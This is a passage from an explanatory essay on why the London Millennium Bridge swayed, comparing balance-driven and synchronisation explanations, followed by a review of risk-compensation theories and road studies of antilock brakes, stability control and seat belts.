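Anna and Ben illustrate σ₁, which Belykh and colleagues found matters most in starting large sway. Any tendency to fall into step would appear mainly in σ₂. In *Supplementary information for Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, Belykh, Bocian and colleagues report that σ₂ also matters when walkers can adjust their timing, and plays a significant role in the model where they adjust it most. The researchers found that σ₃ contributes little.

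### Were people on real bridges in step?

The critical number of walkers can't settle the dispute because both explanations can predict it correctly. Bocian and colleagues complain that many models based on falling into step are calibrated to Arup's results. Belykh, Jeter and Belykh also chose some of the parameters in their 2017 paper so that the sway would start at 165 walkers. A better test is to look at how people stepped.

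Videos of the opening day seem to show people moving together, but Belykh and colleagues say the videos show heads and upper bodies, and they know of no footage that shows feet landing together. Anyone who adds energy to the deck must sway partly at the deck's frequency, so people's heads would sway with the deck whether or not their steps were synchronized. On the Millennium Bridge, people's sideways forces followed the deck's motion, but their vertical forces were random. If their feet had been landing together, the vertical forces should have been synchronized too.

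Belykh and colleagues also reviewed reports of sideways sway on almost 30 bridges. These are some of the more informative cases:

| Bridge | Sideways frequency (Hz) | Evidence that people were in step |
|---|---|---|
| Toda Park, Japan | 0.9 | At most 20% of the crowd, estimated from video |
| Millennium Bridge | 0.5, 0.8, 1.0 | No direct evidence; people drifted in and out of time with the deck |
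| Maple Valley, Japan | 0.88, 1.02 | Sensors on walkers' waists showed some matching, which came and went |
| Changi Mezzanine, Singapore | 0.9 | None |
| Clifton, Bristol | 0.53, 0.77 | Evidence that they were not |
| Weil-am-Rhein, on the Swiss border | 0.95 | A limited effect in a test with 800 people |
| Luiz I, Portugal | 0.73, 0.95 | None; either mode can become unstable on its own |

An entry of "none" means little if nobody recorded the footsteps, and Maple Valley gives the first explanation some support. But the frequencies are harder to explain this way. At Clifton, two modes swayed at once, neither matched the average walking frequency, and people can't walk in step with two different rhythms. To match the 0.49 Hz sway of the Millennium Bridge's centre span, people would have had to walk at about half their usual pace.

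### Which came first in the simulations

Belykh and colleagues simulated a crowd on a deck like the Millennium Bridge's to find out whether people have to fall into step before a bridge sways. They started with two walkers and added another every 20 seconds, up to 275. Each walker had a random starting phase and a slightly different body and rhythm, and reacted only to the deck, not to other walkers.

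They ran this with three models of walking. In the first, based on Macdonald's, the timing of steps is fixed, so walkers cannot fall into step. The second lets the timing shift slightly when someone steps wider than usual. In the third, a walker changes feet whenever their body crosses the midline, which makes them very prone to falling into step.

In all three models, large sway began when the total damping fell below zero. In the first, the sway then grew without limit, which is unrealistic. In the other two, it levelled off, and r, which measures how closely the walkers are in step, rose only after the sway had begun. So even walkers with a strong tendency to fall into step did so too late to have started the sway.

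Joshi and Srinivasan had found similar evidence in an earlier study, *Walking crowds on a shaky surface* (2018), which simulated crowds of two-legged walkers. The simulated walkers fell into step under some conditions but could also shake the bridge without doing so. When the bridge shook, they took wider steps and used more energy.

### What remains of the first explanation

In 2017 Belykh, Jeter and Belykh used the third model to argue that the Millennium Bridge could not have swayed so far unless people were in step. Describing the video of the opening day to Popular Science, Igor Belykh said that people "start falling in step" and then the bridge wobbles significantly. But in the 2017 paper the three researchers already doubted that falling into step had started the movement, because their simulated walkers kept slipping in and out of time with the deck when it began.

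Belykh and colleagues say that the results differ because of how the simulations added people. In the 2017 paper, the researchers simulated a crowd of fixed size for a long time before trying a larger one. By the end of such a run, a large crowd is in step and the bridge is swaying, so it is easy to conclude that walking in step caused the swaying. Adding people one at a time, as the researchers did in 2021, shows which came first. Belykh told the University of Bristol that he had tried to apply the theory of synchronisation to bridges, and saw that there was "a different story" only after working with colleagues there. Allan McRobie, an engineer at Cambridge, co-wrote both the 2005 and 2021 papers.

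The 2021 formula also does not cover the case where walkers are most likely to fall into step. Its derivation assumes that everyone has a slightly different rhythm and that nobody's rhythm matches the deck's. Belykh and colleagues therefore simulated identical walkers whose natural rhythm exactly matched the bridge's. The formula still predicted the onset of large sway in the first two models but was inaccurate in the third, where everyone ended up perfectly in step. However, walkers' negative damping increased sharply before the large sway began, which suggests that it was still the trigger.

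When walkers fell into step, it limited the sway in most of the simulations, but Belykh and colleagues say that in extreme cases it can make the sway worse. Walkers can even steady a bridge, because at some combinations of deck and walking frequency the average walker removes energy from the deck's motion. Treadmill tests have confirmed this, but Belykh and colleagues warn designers not to count on it.

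Balance is the better explanation of how the sway starts. It accounts for Clifton and for the centre span, which falling into step does not. But Belykh and colleagues go too far when they call the textbook account "wildly inaccurate", because much of their case comes from simulations and they have no recording of a crowd's footsteps as a bridge begins to move. A more cautious letter in Physics Today's *London bridges wobble and sway* calls the wobble an unresolved problem because observations on bridges contradict laboratory experiments.

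Some publications still give the older account. Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2022) restated their 2021 case for an audience of mathematicians in SIAM News, again describing the Millennium Bridge as the standard example of synchronisation. Yet *Phase Transitions with Coupled Lasers Array, PhD Research Summary* (2025), which reports a laser experiment inspired by the bridge, says that researchers "fully modeled" the effect as crowd synchronisation in 2005. *A Review on Comfort of Pedestrian Bridges Under Human-Induced Vibrations* also attributes the movement to people falling into step with the deck.

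### Why looking for coordination can miss the danger

If balance is the trigger, people can make a system unstable without acting together or even noticing one another. Their reactions can be small and varied, and some people can even react the opposite way, as long as the average reaction pushes in the direction of the disturbance. Belykh and colleagues suggest that economic booms and busts, and faint sounds that the inner ear produces by itself, may arise in the same way, although they do not test either idea.

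Someone watching for coordinated behaviour could therefore see nothing wrong. Suppose an engineer tracks r as a crowd gathers on a bridge with a critical number of 195. With 190 people walking at random, r is typically about 0.07. With 200 it is still about 0.07, but the bridge is now unstable. By the time r rises, the deck is already swaying. Telling people to break step, the army's traditional precaution, would not help either, because they are already walking out of step when the instability begins.

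Assuming that sway requires people to fall into step can also mislead designers about which frequencies are safe. It implies that a bridge with a sideways frequency of 0.4 Hz is safe because nobody would slow down enough to match it, reasoning that Belykh and colleagues call potentially dangerous. In their simulations, the critical number of walkers was lowest when the deck's frequency was about 1.3 times the walkers' (1.1 times in the third model), rather than when the two matched. They found no range of frequencies that a designer could avoid to prevent sway, and recommend enough damping instead. Arup's repair works under either explanation because dampers absorb the energy whether or not people are in step.

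Damping is an earlier warning sign than r. Each walker removes a little of it, so the sway from a small push takes longer to die away as the crowd grows. An engineer who timed this with 50, 100 and 150 people on the deck could see the crowd nearing the critical number while everyone was still walking comfortably and out of step.

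## Why a safer car might be driven less safely

Walkers on a swaying bridge have to react to keep their balance, but drivers of a safer car can choose whether to keep the extra safety or use some of it to go faster. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) quotes a 1938 paper in which Gibson and Crooks doubted that better brakes would make driving safer. They argued that drivers soon learn how much less room they need to stop, and then leave themselves less room.

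In 1949 Smeed agreed that there would nearly always be some tendency for drivers to respond to safety measures by driving less safely. But he saw no reason why this should always lead to exactly as many accidents as there would have been without the measures. Later theories differ mainly on this point.

### How to calculate the offset

Suppose a device cuts deaths per crash by 25%. If people drive as before, deaths also fall by 25%. If they drive a little faster and have 10% more crashes, deaths are 0.75 × 1.10 = 0.825 of what they were, a fall of only 17.5%. The offset is the share of the expected benefit that has been lost:

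offset = 1 − (actual reduction ÷ expected reduction) = 1 − 17.5/25 = 30%.

| Rise in crashes | Change in deaths | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −25% | 0 |
| 10% | −17.5% | 30% |
| 20% | −10% | 60% |
| One third | 0 | 100% |
| 50% | +12.5% | 150% |

If a device cuts the risk of harm in a crash by 25%, a one-third rise in crashes cancels the benefit, because 0.75 × 4/3 = 1. The more effective the device, the larger the rise needed. Seat belts reduce a front-seat occupant's chance of dying in a crash by 40–50%, according to figures cited by Vrolix, so belted drivers would have to crash 67–100% more often to lose the whole benefit.

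Leonard Evans, a scientist at General Motors, uses an equivalent formula. Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, writes

actual change in safety = (1 + f) × expected change,

where f measures how people respond. The offset is −f, so an offset of 30% means f = −0.3. But f can also be positive. Fastening a seat belt might remind a driver that crashes happen, for example, and lead to more careful driving.

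Any error in the expected reduction also changes the offset. If engineers expect the device to prevent 25% of deaths but it prevents only 20%, the formula gives an offset of 20% even if nobody drives differently.

### Peltzman's driver

In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman (1975) models drivers as wanting both to stay alive and to have what he calls driving intensity, which includes speed and thrills. More intensity means a higher chance of dying. A safety device reduces the extra risk that comes with going faster, so drivers will usually choose to go faster. Peltzman argued that regulation had reduced what drivers stood to lose in an accident and so prompted them to take more risks.

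A simple version shows what determines the size of the offset. Let x be driving intensity and p the risk of death per unit of intensity, so the driver's total risk is px. Suppose that x is proportional to p^(−e), where e measures how strongly the driver responds to the "price" of speed. Total risk is then proportional to p^(1−e). If a device cuts p by 25%, the results are:

| Response to price, e | Change in intensity | Change in risk of death | Offset |
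|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | −25% | 0 |
| 1/3 | +10% | −17% | About 30% |
| 1 | +33% | None | 100% |
| 1.5 | +54% | +15% | About 160% |

Peltzman's theory implies that e is above zero but doesn't determine how large it is, so the offset could be partial, complete or more than complete. His claim that American drivers had used up the whole benefit came from accident statistics, not from the model. In the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), Peltzman recalls asking a research assistant to estimate how many people would have died without seat belts. The assistant could not find any benefit, and they then looked into why.

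Evans doubts that drivers make this kind of trade. He finds it hard to imagine a drunk driver speeding up to get home at 1:42 a.m. instead of 1:45. He also mentions an August survey in Kuwait in which 30% of car occupants had no destination and were just keeping cool in their air-conditioned cars. But Peltzman's model doesn't require drivers to care only about time. Vrolix notes that Orr later widened "intensity" to include driving when tired or in bad weather, and letting small children stand in the front seat.

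### How the harm can move outside the car

A device that protects people inside a car does not protect a pedestrian the car hits. If drivers respond by taking more risks, the occupants can still be safer than before while people outside the car are in more danger.

Suppose that 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians and cyclists die each year. A device cuts occupants' deaths per crash by 25%, and crashes of all kinds then rise by the same percentage:

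| Rise in crashes | Occupant deaths | Deaths outside the car | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No device | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 0 | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| 10% | 66 | 22 | 88 |
| 25% | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| 30% | 78 | 26 | 104 |

If crashes rise by 10%, the device saves 12 lives instead of 20, an offset of 40%. For occupants alone, the offset is 30%. If crashes rise by 30%, occupants are still slightly safer than before, but more people die in total. Counting only occupants would therefore make the device seem better than it is.

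Peltzman believed that something like this had happened in the United States. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977) reports his conclusion that an increase in deaths outside cars offset the benefit to occupants, and contrasts it with studies that found substantial reductions in occupant deaths. A shift in deaths from occupants to people outside cars would be a sign of compensation, but pedestrian deaths can also rise for other reasons, such as more people walking.

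### Wilde's target and Adams's thermostat

The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim, which he called risk homeostasis. In this theory, as the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) describes it, people have a target level of risk that they will accept in exchange for the benefits of an activity. They compare this target with the risk they perceive. If driving seems safer than the target, they drive faster or less carefully, and if it seems more dangerous, they take more care. Their combined actions produce the accident rate, which affects how dangerous driving seems.

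A thermostat works in much the same way. Opening a window cools the house for a while, but the heating brings the temperature back, and only a new setting changes it for good. Wilde likewise expected safety measures to have no lasting effect unless they changed the level of risk drivers accept, for example by rewarding drivers who avoid accidents.

Suppose a device lowers the risk by 25%, and each month drivers close a fifth of the gap between the actual risk and their target. The gap is 20% after one month, 16% after two and less than 2% after a year. If they closed only a tenth of it each month, the gap would take longer to disappear, but riskier driving would still eventually cancel the device's whole benefit. The risk could stay higher than it was before the device only if drivers consistently overestimated how safe they were.

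The geographer John Adams also used the thermostat comparison. According to the publisher's description of *Risk* (Adams, 1995), he also predicted that risk would return to its original level. Adams put more emphasis on how people judge risks. In his account, they weigh rewards against dangers and see both through cultural "filters" formed by their past experience. One example in *Risk* is a toddler learning to walk, who accepts some falls because walking is worth it.

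### When people are likely to compensate

None of these theories predicts which devices will change people's driving. Vrolix describes four conditions that Hedlund proposed in a lecture on injury prevention published in 2000. Hedlund does not expect drivers to compensate unless they notice the safety measure, are affected by it, have a motive to behave differently and are free to do so.

The conditions give different answers for three common devices:

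| Condition | Steering column that absorbs energy in a crash | Seat belt | Antilock brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices it | No | Yes, on every trip | Yes, especially in hard braking |
| Is affected by it | Not until a crash | May feel safer, but the car handles as before | Yes, the car is easier to control |
| Has a motive to change | No | Weak, because crashes are still unpleasant and expensive | Stronger, because braking later saves time |
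| Is free to change | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the limits of traffic and policing |
| Likely compensation | None | Little | Some |

Elvik, whose work Vrolix also reviews, likewise expected people to compensate more for measures that prevent crashes than for those that reduce injuries. Drivers notice improved brakes every time they slow down, but may never have a crash in which the steering column matters. Evans reports that no safety change invisible to road users has measurably changed their behavior.

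This makes Peltzman's result harder to explain. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists the energy-absorbing column among the devices he studied, along with padded instrument panels and windshields that resist penetration. If hidden devices provided half the benefit and drivers responded only to the visible ones, they would have to give up twice the benefit of the visible devices to cancel the total benefit. Drivers might instead have responded to a general belief that newer cars were safer, but Evans thinks such effects are tiny.

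The seat belt is the hardest of the three to judge. Drivers know they are wearing one, but death in a crash may seem too remote to affect how they drive. Evans suggests that a small fine does more to control speed than the risk of dying. He also imagined a padded "invulnerability vehicle" and a flimsy "death trap" with a sharp spike sticking out of the steering column. Commercial Motor's *John Adams* (1987) reports that, according to Evans, safety experts could not agree which would be more likely to kill its driver. The spike might frighten people into driving slowly because it is harder to forget than an ordinary steering column.

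One experiment complicates the condition that people must notice the protection. Gamble and Walker gave some participants a bicycle helmet and others a baseball cap, and told both groups that the headgear was there to hold an eye tracker. Those with the helmet scored higher on laboratory tests of risk-taking, although it could not protect them from anything in the tests. Gamble and Walker suggest that the helmet made them think of safety unconsciously. But people can see and feel a helmet, so the experiment doesn't show that they would respond to a part hidden inside a steering column.

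### Can anything refute risk homeostasis?

To test Wilde's theory, researchers would need a way to make roads safer without changing how much risk people will accept. If accidents per hour of driving then fell and stayed down, the theory would be wrong. But if researchers can't separately measure the level of risk people accept, a defender of the theory can always say that this level fell too.

Risk homeostasis theory is true by definition if people's target level of risk is whatever level they end up taking. Hoyes, in *Risk homeostasis theory*, points out that before-and-after studies can show what happened to accidents, but not whether people have a target or what would change it. Simulators let researchers change the rewards for safe and risky driving, but the drivers face no risk of dying in a simulated crash. Evans mentions attempts to measure drivers' sense of risk from their bodily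 responses, but in 1991 he knew of none from recent decades.

*People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, a study from the COVID-19 pandemic, separates risk compensation from risk homeostasis. It treats compensation as a change in behaviour, which researchers can measure by how close people stand to someone wearing a mask. Homeostasis is the claim that people act to restore the level of perceived risk they prefer. The study found that people stood closer to someone wearing a mask, but that compensation was at best partial.

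Homeostasis also depends on drivers learning that the risk has changed. *Do Safety Measures Really Work?* lists the assumptions: people have a simple idea of accident risk, detect every change in it, eventually compensate completely, and cannot be prevented from doing so. Hidden safety devices challenge the second assumption, because drivers may not notice them. Wilde's answer was that the accident rate itself affects people's sense of danger. O'Neill and Williams, in *Risk homeostasis hypothesis*, find this implausible, because few drivers follow accident statistics and nothing signals a change to them as a thermostat does to a furnace.

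Death rates also count against the theory. Evans notes that deaths per kilometre on some American rural roads were nine times those on urban interstates. If drivers averaged 90 km/h on the interstate, they would have to drive at 10 km/h on the rural roads to have the same number of deaths per hour. Deaths per kilometre in the United States as a whole were also about ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988, a difference that Evans says no reasonable conversion to accidents per hour could remove. The national figures matter because defenders could reply to the road comparison that the theory concerns a population's average risk over time, not the risk on every road.

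Wilde preferred to count deaths per head of population, and said this rate showed no clear trend between 1927 and 1987. O'Neill and Williams replied that it fell by 26% in the United States between 1966 and 1987 and by another 18% by the time they wrote, or about 39% in total. A steady rate per head is also a different prediction from a steady rate per hour. If people drive for more hours while deaths per head stay the same, each hour has become safer.

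Evans (1986), in *Risk Homeostasis Theory and Traffic Accident Data*, concluded that complete cancellation of a safety gain is possible but not common, and that the theory should be rejected. Wilde (1986), in *Notes on the Interpretation of Traffic Accident Data and of Risk Homeostasis*, replied that some of Evans's evidence was consistent with the theory and some was wrong. Wilde's supporters also cite Sweden's switch to driving on the right in 1967. Serious accidents fell at first, then returned to their earlier trend as people realised the roads were less dangerous than they had feared. But the switch had not made the roads permanently safer, so a theory of partial compensation would also predict a return to the earlier trend.

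Another defence of the theory is that the risk has moved to other activities. The ILO Encyclopaedia gives the hypothetical example of a cigarette that is half as deadly. Smokers smoke twice as many and more people take up smoking, but people give up other unhealthy habits, so the overall death rate stays about the same. By this reasoning, a fall in road deaths would not refute the theory unless researchers also counted deaths from all other activities.

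Adams (1988), in *Risk homeostasis and the purpose of safety regulation*, called the theory plausible but accepted that it could not be tested, because nobody can measure target risk and no index covers all accident losses. Without those measurements, the claim of complete compensation has little support, and when researchers have tested it against accident rates, it has fitted the data poorly. The weaker claim that people sometimes compensate doesn't have this problem, and even O'Neill and Williams accept that better brakes or headlights may lead people to drive faster.

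### Why compensation usually settles

Walkers made the Millennium Bridge's sway grow, but a driver who compensates works against the original change, so the loop gain g is negative.

If drivers offset 30% of the expected benefit, 70% remains. Setting 1/(1 − g) equal to 0.7 gives g ≈ −0.43. Drivers at first give up 43% of the extra safety, then notice that they are less safe than they thought and drive a little more carefully, which restores about 18%. The corrections get smaller, and the benefit settles at 70%. No finite value of g in this formula gives a complete offset, but a thermostat can achieve one because it keeps adjusting until it reaches its target.

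Drivers who feel less safe have a reason to slow down, which limits the harm to themselves. Pedestrians who feel less safe can't slow the cars down, but they can stay away from the road. *Risky Business*, an essay on road danger, says that the number of children killed in British road accidents had fallen to about a third of what it was in 1922, when there was hardly any traffic. It attributes the fall to parents keeping children off streets they consider too dangerous, which also means the children have lost the use of those streets.

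## What road studies found about risk compensation

Antilock brakes are a good test of risk compensation, because drivers can feel them working and can use the extra control to go faster or brake later. Without them, most people brake too hard in an emergency and lock the wheels. A car with locked front wheels slides straight on even if the driver turns the steering wheel. An antilock brake system (ABS) senses when a wheel is about to lock, then releases and reapplies the brake on that wheel many times a second, so the driver can brake hard and still steer.

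When expert drivers tried ABS on test tracks, it made cars more stable and shortened stops on many surfaces, especially wet ones, according to Kahane and Dang (2009) in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*, a report for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Evans, in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, reports that an analysis of past German crashes predicted severe crashes would fall by 10–15% if every car had ABS.

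### The antilock-brake anomaly

The first American crash data on ABS were disappointing. In 1994 NHTSA compared fatal crashes for a group of car models in the last two model years without ABS and the first two with it. It used crashes between vehicles on dry roads as a baseline, because ABS seemed to have little effect on them.

| Fatal crashes, 1989–93 | Last two model years without ABS | First two with ABS |
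|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles, dry road (the yardstick) | 1,021 | 858 |
| Between vehicles, wet road | 246 | 158 |
| Rollovers and impacts with fixed objects | 431 | 463 |

For every 1,000 comparison crashes, crashes between vehicles on wet roads fell 24%, from 241 to 184. Fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists also became rarer. But rollovers and impacts with fixed objects such as trees, which mostly happen when a car runs off the road, rose 28%, from 422 to 540 per 1,000 comparison crashes. Overall, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

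The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found the same 28% rise in run-off-road crashes for 1993–95. Cars with ABS were more likely to be in crashes that killed their own occupants and less likely to be in crashes that killed other people. Peltzman had reported the opposite pattern for the safety standards of the 1960s, with fewer deaths among occupants and more among people outside the car.

Evans cites an American analysis of insurance claims that found no change in how often or how severely cars with ABS crashed. A Canadian analysis found 9% fewer claims, but the average claim was 10% larger, so the total cost hardly changed (0.91 × 1.10 ≈ 1.00).

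NHTSA considered other explanations besides compensation. Drivers might have taken their foot off the brake pedal when it vibrated, or pumped it as they had learned to with older brakes. They might have swerved in a panic and, because ABS let the car respond, steered off the road. The cars might also have become sportier in the same years.

Drivers who compensate behave differently before anything goes wrong, for example by following other cars more closely, while drivers who misuse the brakes drive as before until an emergency, then make a mistake. Researchers can therefore look for compensation in ordinary driving and for misuse in staged emergencies. Mistakes caused by unfamiliarity should also become rarer as people get used to ABS, whereas compensation should last, or even grow as drivers learn what the brakes can do.

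### The Munich taxis

People who choose a safer car may already drive differently. Pfafferott, in *Behavioural Adaptation to Vehicle Design*, cites a German ranking of 70 car models by accident rate, adjusted for mileage. Fast, sporty cars had some of the highest rates, although they were generally well equipped to avoid accidents. Pfafferott suggests that drivers had offset the extra safety by driving faster. But people who already liked driving fast were probably more likely to buy these cars.

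In a study of Munich taxis, Aschenbrenner, Biehl and Wurm avoided this problem by assigning drivers at random to taxis with or without ABS. With enough drivers, both groups should contain about the same mix of cautious and reckless people. The researchers wanted to test Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, which implied that ABS would not reduce accidents in the long run.

The researchers collected accident records for 1981–83, then studied drivers' acceleration, behaviour and attitudes in 1985–86. Accounts of the main result differ slightly. Evans reports no overall difference in crash rates between the groups, while Pfafferott writes that drivers with ABS had "rather more" accidents. Both could be right if the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

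The two groups had different kinds of crashes. According to Evans, the crashes that ABS apparently caused were less severe than those it prevented, so ABS may still have reduced harm. If ABS prevented ten crashes with two injuries each and caused ten with one injury each, the crash rate would stay the same but ten fewer people would be hurt. An unchanged crash rate doesn't prove that drivers gave up the whole benefit.

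The researchers identified six ways drivers compensated. For example, some paid less attention because they felt safer, and some overestimated how safe they were in certain conditions. These are changes in ordinary driving rather than mistakes with the brake pedal. Unfamiliarity with the car is also a less likely explanation for taxi drivers, who drive all day and soon get used to it. But the team observed the driving only after the crash records ended, so the study can't show that these habits caused the crashes.

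Taxi drivers may also compensate more than other drivers, because using better brakes to drive faster lets them finish trips sooner, carry more passengers and earn more.

### Closer gaps near Oslo, similar speeds in Ohio

In Norway, researchers unobtrusively filmed 213 taxis in traffic on the way to Oslo airport. On arrival, the drivers answered questions about themselves, their driving and their cars. *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997) reports that taxis with ABS left significantly less time between themselves and the vehicle in front. In 1938, Gibson and Crooks had predicted this change for cars with better brakes.

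Taxis with ABS were no faster than taxis without it, but the traffic was dense, so drivers may not have been able to choose their speed. Drivers with ABS also changed lanes less often and were less likely to wear seat belts. Further analysis suggested that differences between the drivers, or other features of their cars, might explain both findings.

Misuse of the brake pedal can't explain the shorter gaps, because the cameras recorded ordinary driving rather than emergency stops. But the taxis weren't assigned at random, so drivers who already liked to follow closely may have ended up with ABS. The results fit Elvik's expectation that drivers compensate more for devices that prevent crashes.

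Drivers who follow more closely because they have better brakes can still keep some of the safety benefit. Evans used police records from five American states to compare seven 1992 General Motors models, which had ABS, with their 1991 versions, which did not. He estimated that on wet roads ABS reduced the risk of running into the vehicle ahead by 32%, with a standard error of 8 percentage points.

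On the same roads, cars with ABS had a 30% higher risk of being hit from behind, with a standard error of 14 points. Perhaps the drivers behind could not stop as quickly, in which case ABS changed who hit whom without making anyone more reckless. Both estimates assume that ABS didn't affect side impacts, which Evans used to measure how much driving each group of cars did.

Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, compared the speeds of vehicles with and without antilock brakes (ABS) on four highways in Ohio. They measured the speeds of departing vehicles with a laser gun from bridges over the road, and filmed the number plates to find out which vehicles had ABS. Among the 7,464 vehicles, those with ABS averaged 69.89 mph and those without averaged 69.50 mph.

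The gap of 0.4 mph is larger than chance would usually produce, since with so many vehicles the standard error is only about 0.12 mph. But ABS was more common on newer cars, and people drove newer cars faster. When Mazzae and colleagues allowed for model year, location and wet or dry pavement, brake type had no significant effect on speed.

The report's results are not entirely consistent. Its text reports no significant difference between brake types at any speed, but a breakdown in the same report gives p-values of 0.001 to 0.011 for vehicles travelling at least 66, 67, 68 or 69 mph. If those p-values are correct, a difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance. Even so, a car travelling 0.4 mph faster has only about 1% more energy in a crash, which could hardly explain 28% more fatal run-off-road crashes.

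Mazzae and colleagues measured only speed, and only in daylight on divided highways. They didn't measure the distance between vehicles, which did differ near Oslo. Their evidence is therefore too narrow to support their conclusion that drivers don't adapt to ABS in the real world. They also acknowledge that some groups, such as drunk drivers or people who enjoy taking risks, might adapt even if the average driver does not.

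### Whether drivers know what the brakes can do

A study on a closed course suggests that drivers are more likely to compensate when they have felt the benefit themselves. In 1991 Smiley and Rochford explained the advantages of ABS to 40 people, who then drove a car with it. Half first practised emergency braking for 30 minutes. Another 40 people drove with standard brakes, half after practice. The people who had practised with ABS drove faster on both wet and dry roads. Those who had only heard the explanation were not significantly faster than drivers with standard brakes.

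In this experiment, familiarity with ABS made people drive faster. Most American drivers had much less experience with it. In a national telephone survey for NHTSA, 65% of drivers whose cars had ABS had received no instruction on its benefits before using it, and 18% of all respondents didn't know whether their car had it. Mazzae and colleagues ask how drivers could adapt to a system many of them knew so little about. One possible answer is that drivers can respond to how a car feels without knowing why it feels that way. Some owners in the survey also believed that ABS let them follow other vehicles more closely.

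NHTSA staged an emergency to test whether drivers misused antilock brakes (ABS). Volunteers thought they were helping researchers collect data on normal driving. After 15 minutes, the experimenters moved a Styrofoam car into their path. Drivers with ABS pressed the brake pedal no harder than drivers without it. On dry pavement, 69% of all the drivers braked too lightly to activate ABS or lock their wheels.

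Some drivers steered too sharply, but few left the road, and on wet pavement ABS significantly reduced crashes. This makes panic steering a less likely explanation for the run-off-road crashes. The test is weaker evidence on whether unfamiliarity with ABS caused them, because the drivers with ABS had received instructions and practised braking beforehand.

### Drinking drivers and the crashes that remained

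In 1995 NHTSA, car makers and insurers began teaching people how to use ABS. They told drivers not to pump the brake pedal and not to let go when it vibrated. Three studies published in 2000–02 found a smaller rise in run-off-road crashes than earlier studies had, or no rise, and any rise for cars was no longer significant.

In one of these studies, Harless and Hoffer traced nearly all of the original rise to drinking drivers. In 1993–95, drinking drivers of cars with ABS were involved in 64% more fatal crashes than expected, and other drivers of these cars in 11% fewer. By 1996–98 the excess among drinking drivers had disappeared. Harless and Hoffer suggested that drinking drivers had at first been especially bad at using ABS, then learned more about it. Risk compensation would not normally disappear as people learned, so this result favours unfamiliarity as the explanation.

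Kahane and Dang found that the increase in fatal run-off-road crashes with ABS had shrunk but not disappeared. From 1995 to 2007, these crashes were 9% more common in cars with ABS than in cars without it (90% confidence interval 3–15%). On wet, snowy or icy roads, where ABS is most likely to activate, the increase was 34%.

They also retested the claim about drinking. When they used separate comparison groups of crashes for drinkers and non-drinkers, ABS was associated with 54% more run-off-road crashes among drinkers and 1% fewer among non-drinkers. But the comparison group for drinkers was small, and it dropped from 272 crashes without ABS to 205 with ABS. This would imply that people drove drunk much less often if their car had ABS. Kahane and Dang thought the drop was probably due to chance.

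Using the number of registered cars instead, they found increases of 11% for drinkers and 4% for non-drinkers. On wet, snowy or icy roads, with the same measure for both groups, the increases were 26% and 23%. They point out that many drunk drivers who run off the road probably don't brake, so ABS can't have affected those crashes. Drinking may have mattered in the early years, but it doesn't explain the increase that remained.

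Changes to particular models don't explain it either. Kahane and Dang divided the cars into four groups, including models that had ABS and later dropped it. In every group, the versions with ABS had more fatal run-off-road crashes on wet, snowy or icy roads.

The fall from 28% to 9% suggests that unfamiliarity caused much of the early problem, but Kahane and Dang could not convincingly explain the rest. NHTSA's research had found little evidence that ABS made drivers more aggressive. One possibility they raise is that hard braking on a wet road uses most of a tyre's grip, so the car may begin to spin if the driver also steers, even moderately. Side impacts with fixed objects, which typically happen when a car is already sliding sideways, rose by 30% on all roads and by 85% on slippery ones. These increases fit that explanation, but a driver who took a bend too fast could crash in the same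 way.

Other crashes became less common. Fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists or animals fell by 13%. Total fatal crashes fell by 1%, which was not a significant difference, and crashes of all severities fell by 6%.

This contradicts a more sweeping claim in Motor Authority's *Airbag and ABS safety in the spotlight again*, which reports that a Purdue University team studied five years of accidents in Washington State and found that ABS and airbags don't reduce accidents or injuries, because people drive more aggressively. The study appears to be *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006). Unless researchers assign the cars, it is hard to separate the effect of a device from the habits of the people who choose it. The national figures also cover many more crashes than the Washington data.

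### Why stability control did better

Electronic stability control (ESC) detects that a car is starting to spin and brakes individual wheels to straighten it. A car with ESC also has ABS. In a 2007 evaluation, NHTSA estimated how much ESC reduced fatal crashes in vehicles that already had ABS:

| Fatal crashes | Cars | Light trucks and vans |
|---|---|---|
| All | −14% | −28% |
| Run-off-road | −36% | −70% |

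The benefit to cars was much larger than the harm associated with ABS. Cars with both systems would have 30% fewer fatal run-off-road crashes than cars with neither (1.09 × 0.64 = 0.70).

These figures come from crashes on public roads, so they already include any change in how people drove. Drivers may have compensated a little. For example, if compensation had cancelled 30% of the expected benefit, ESC would have reduced fatal run-off-road crashes in cars by about 51% without compensation. But if drivers had compensated completely, there would have been no reduction.

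The evaluation included crashes only up to 2004, when few cars had ESC, so a supporter of risk homeostasis could argue that drivers hadn't finished adjusting. Kahane and Dang also call the estimates early. Still, there are reasons to expect drivers to compensate less for ESC than for ABS. ESC acts only when a car has already begun to lose control, so most drivers have few chances to learn what it does. It also works automatically, whereas ABS helps only if the driver keeps pressing the pedal.

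### Seat belts and bicycle helmets

Peltzman studied seat belts and other safety standards using national and state-level statistics rather than by watching drivers. Vrolix describes Peltzman's data as American accident figures for 1947–72. Peltzman found more accidents involving property damage as well as more deaths outside cars, and both would be expected if drivers were taking more risks.

The weak point in Peltzman's analysis is the estimate of how many people would have died without the standards. Suppose 50,000 people a year would die without the standards and 45,000 die with them, so the standards save 5,000 lives. If the forecast of deaths without the standards is 10% too low, it is also 45,000, and the standards appear to have saved nobody. This looks like complete compensation, although drivers have not changed their behavior. The data also end in 1972, when many cars on the road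 still predated the standards. Peltzman's critics cite studies that found substantial reductions in occupant deaths.

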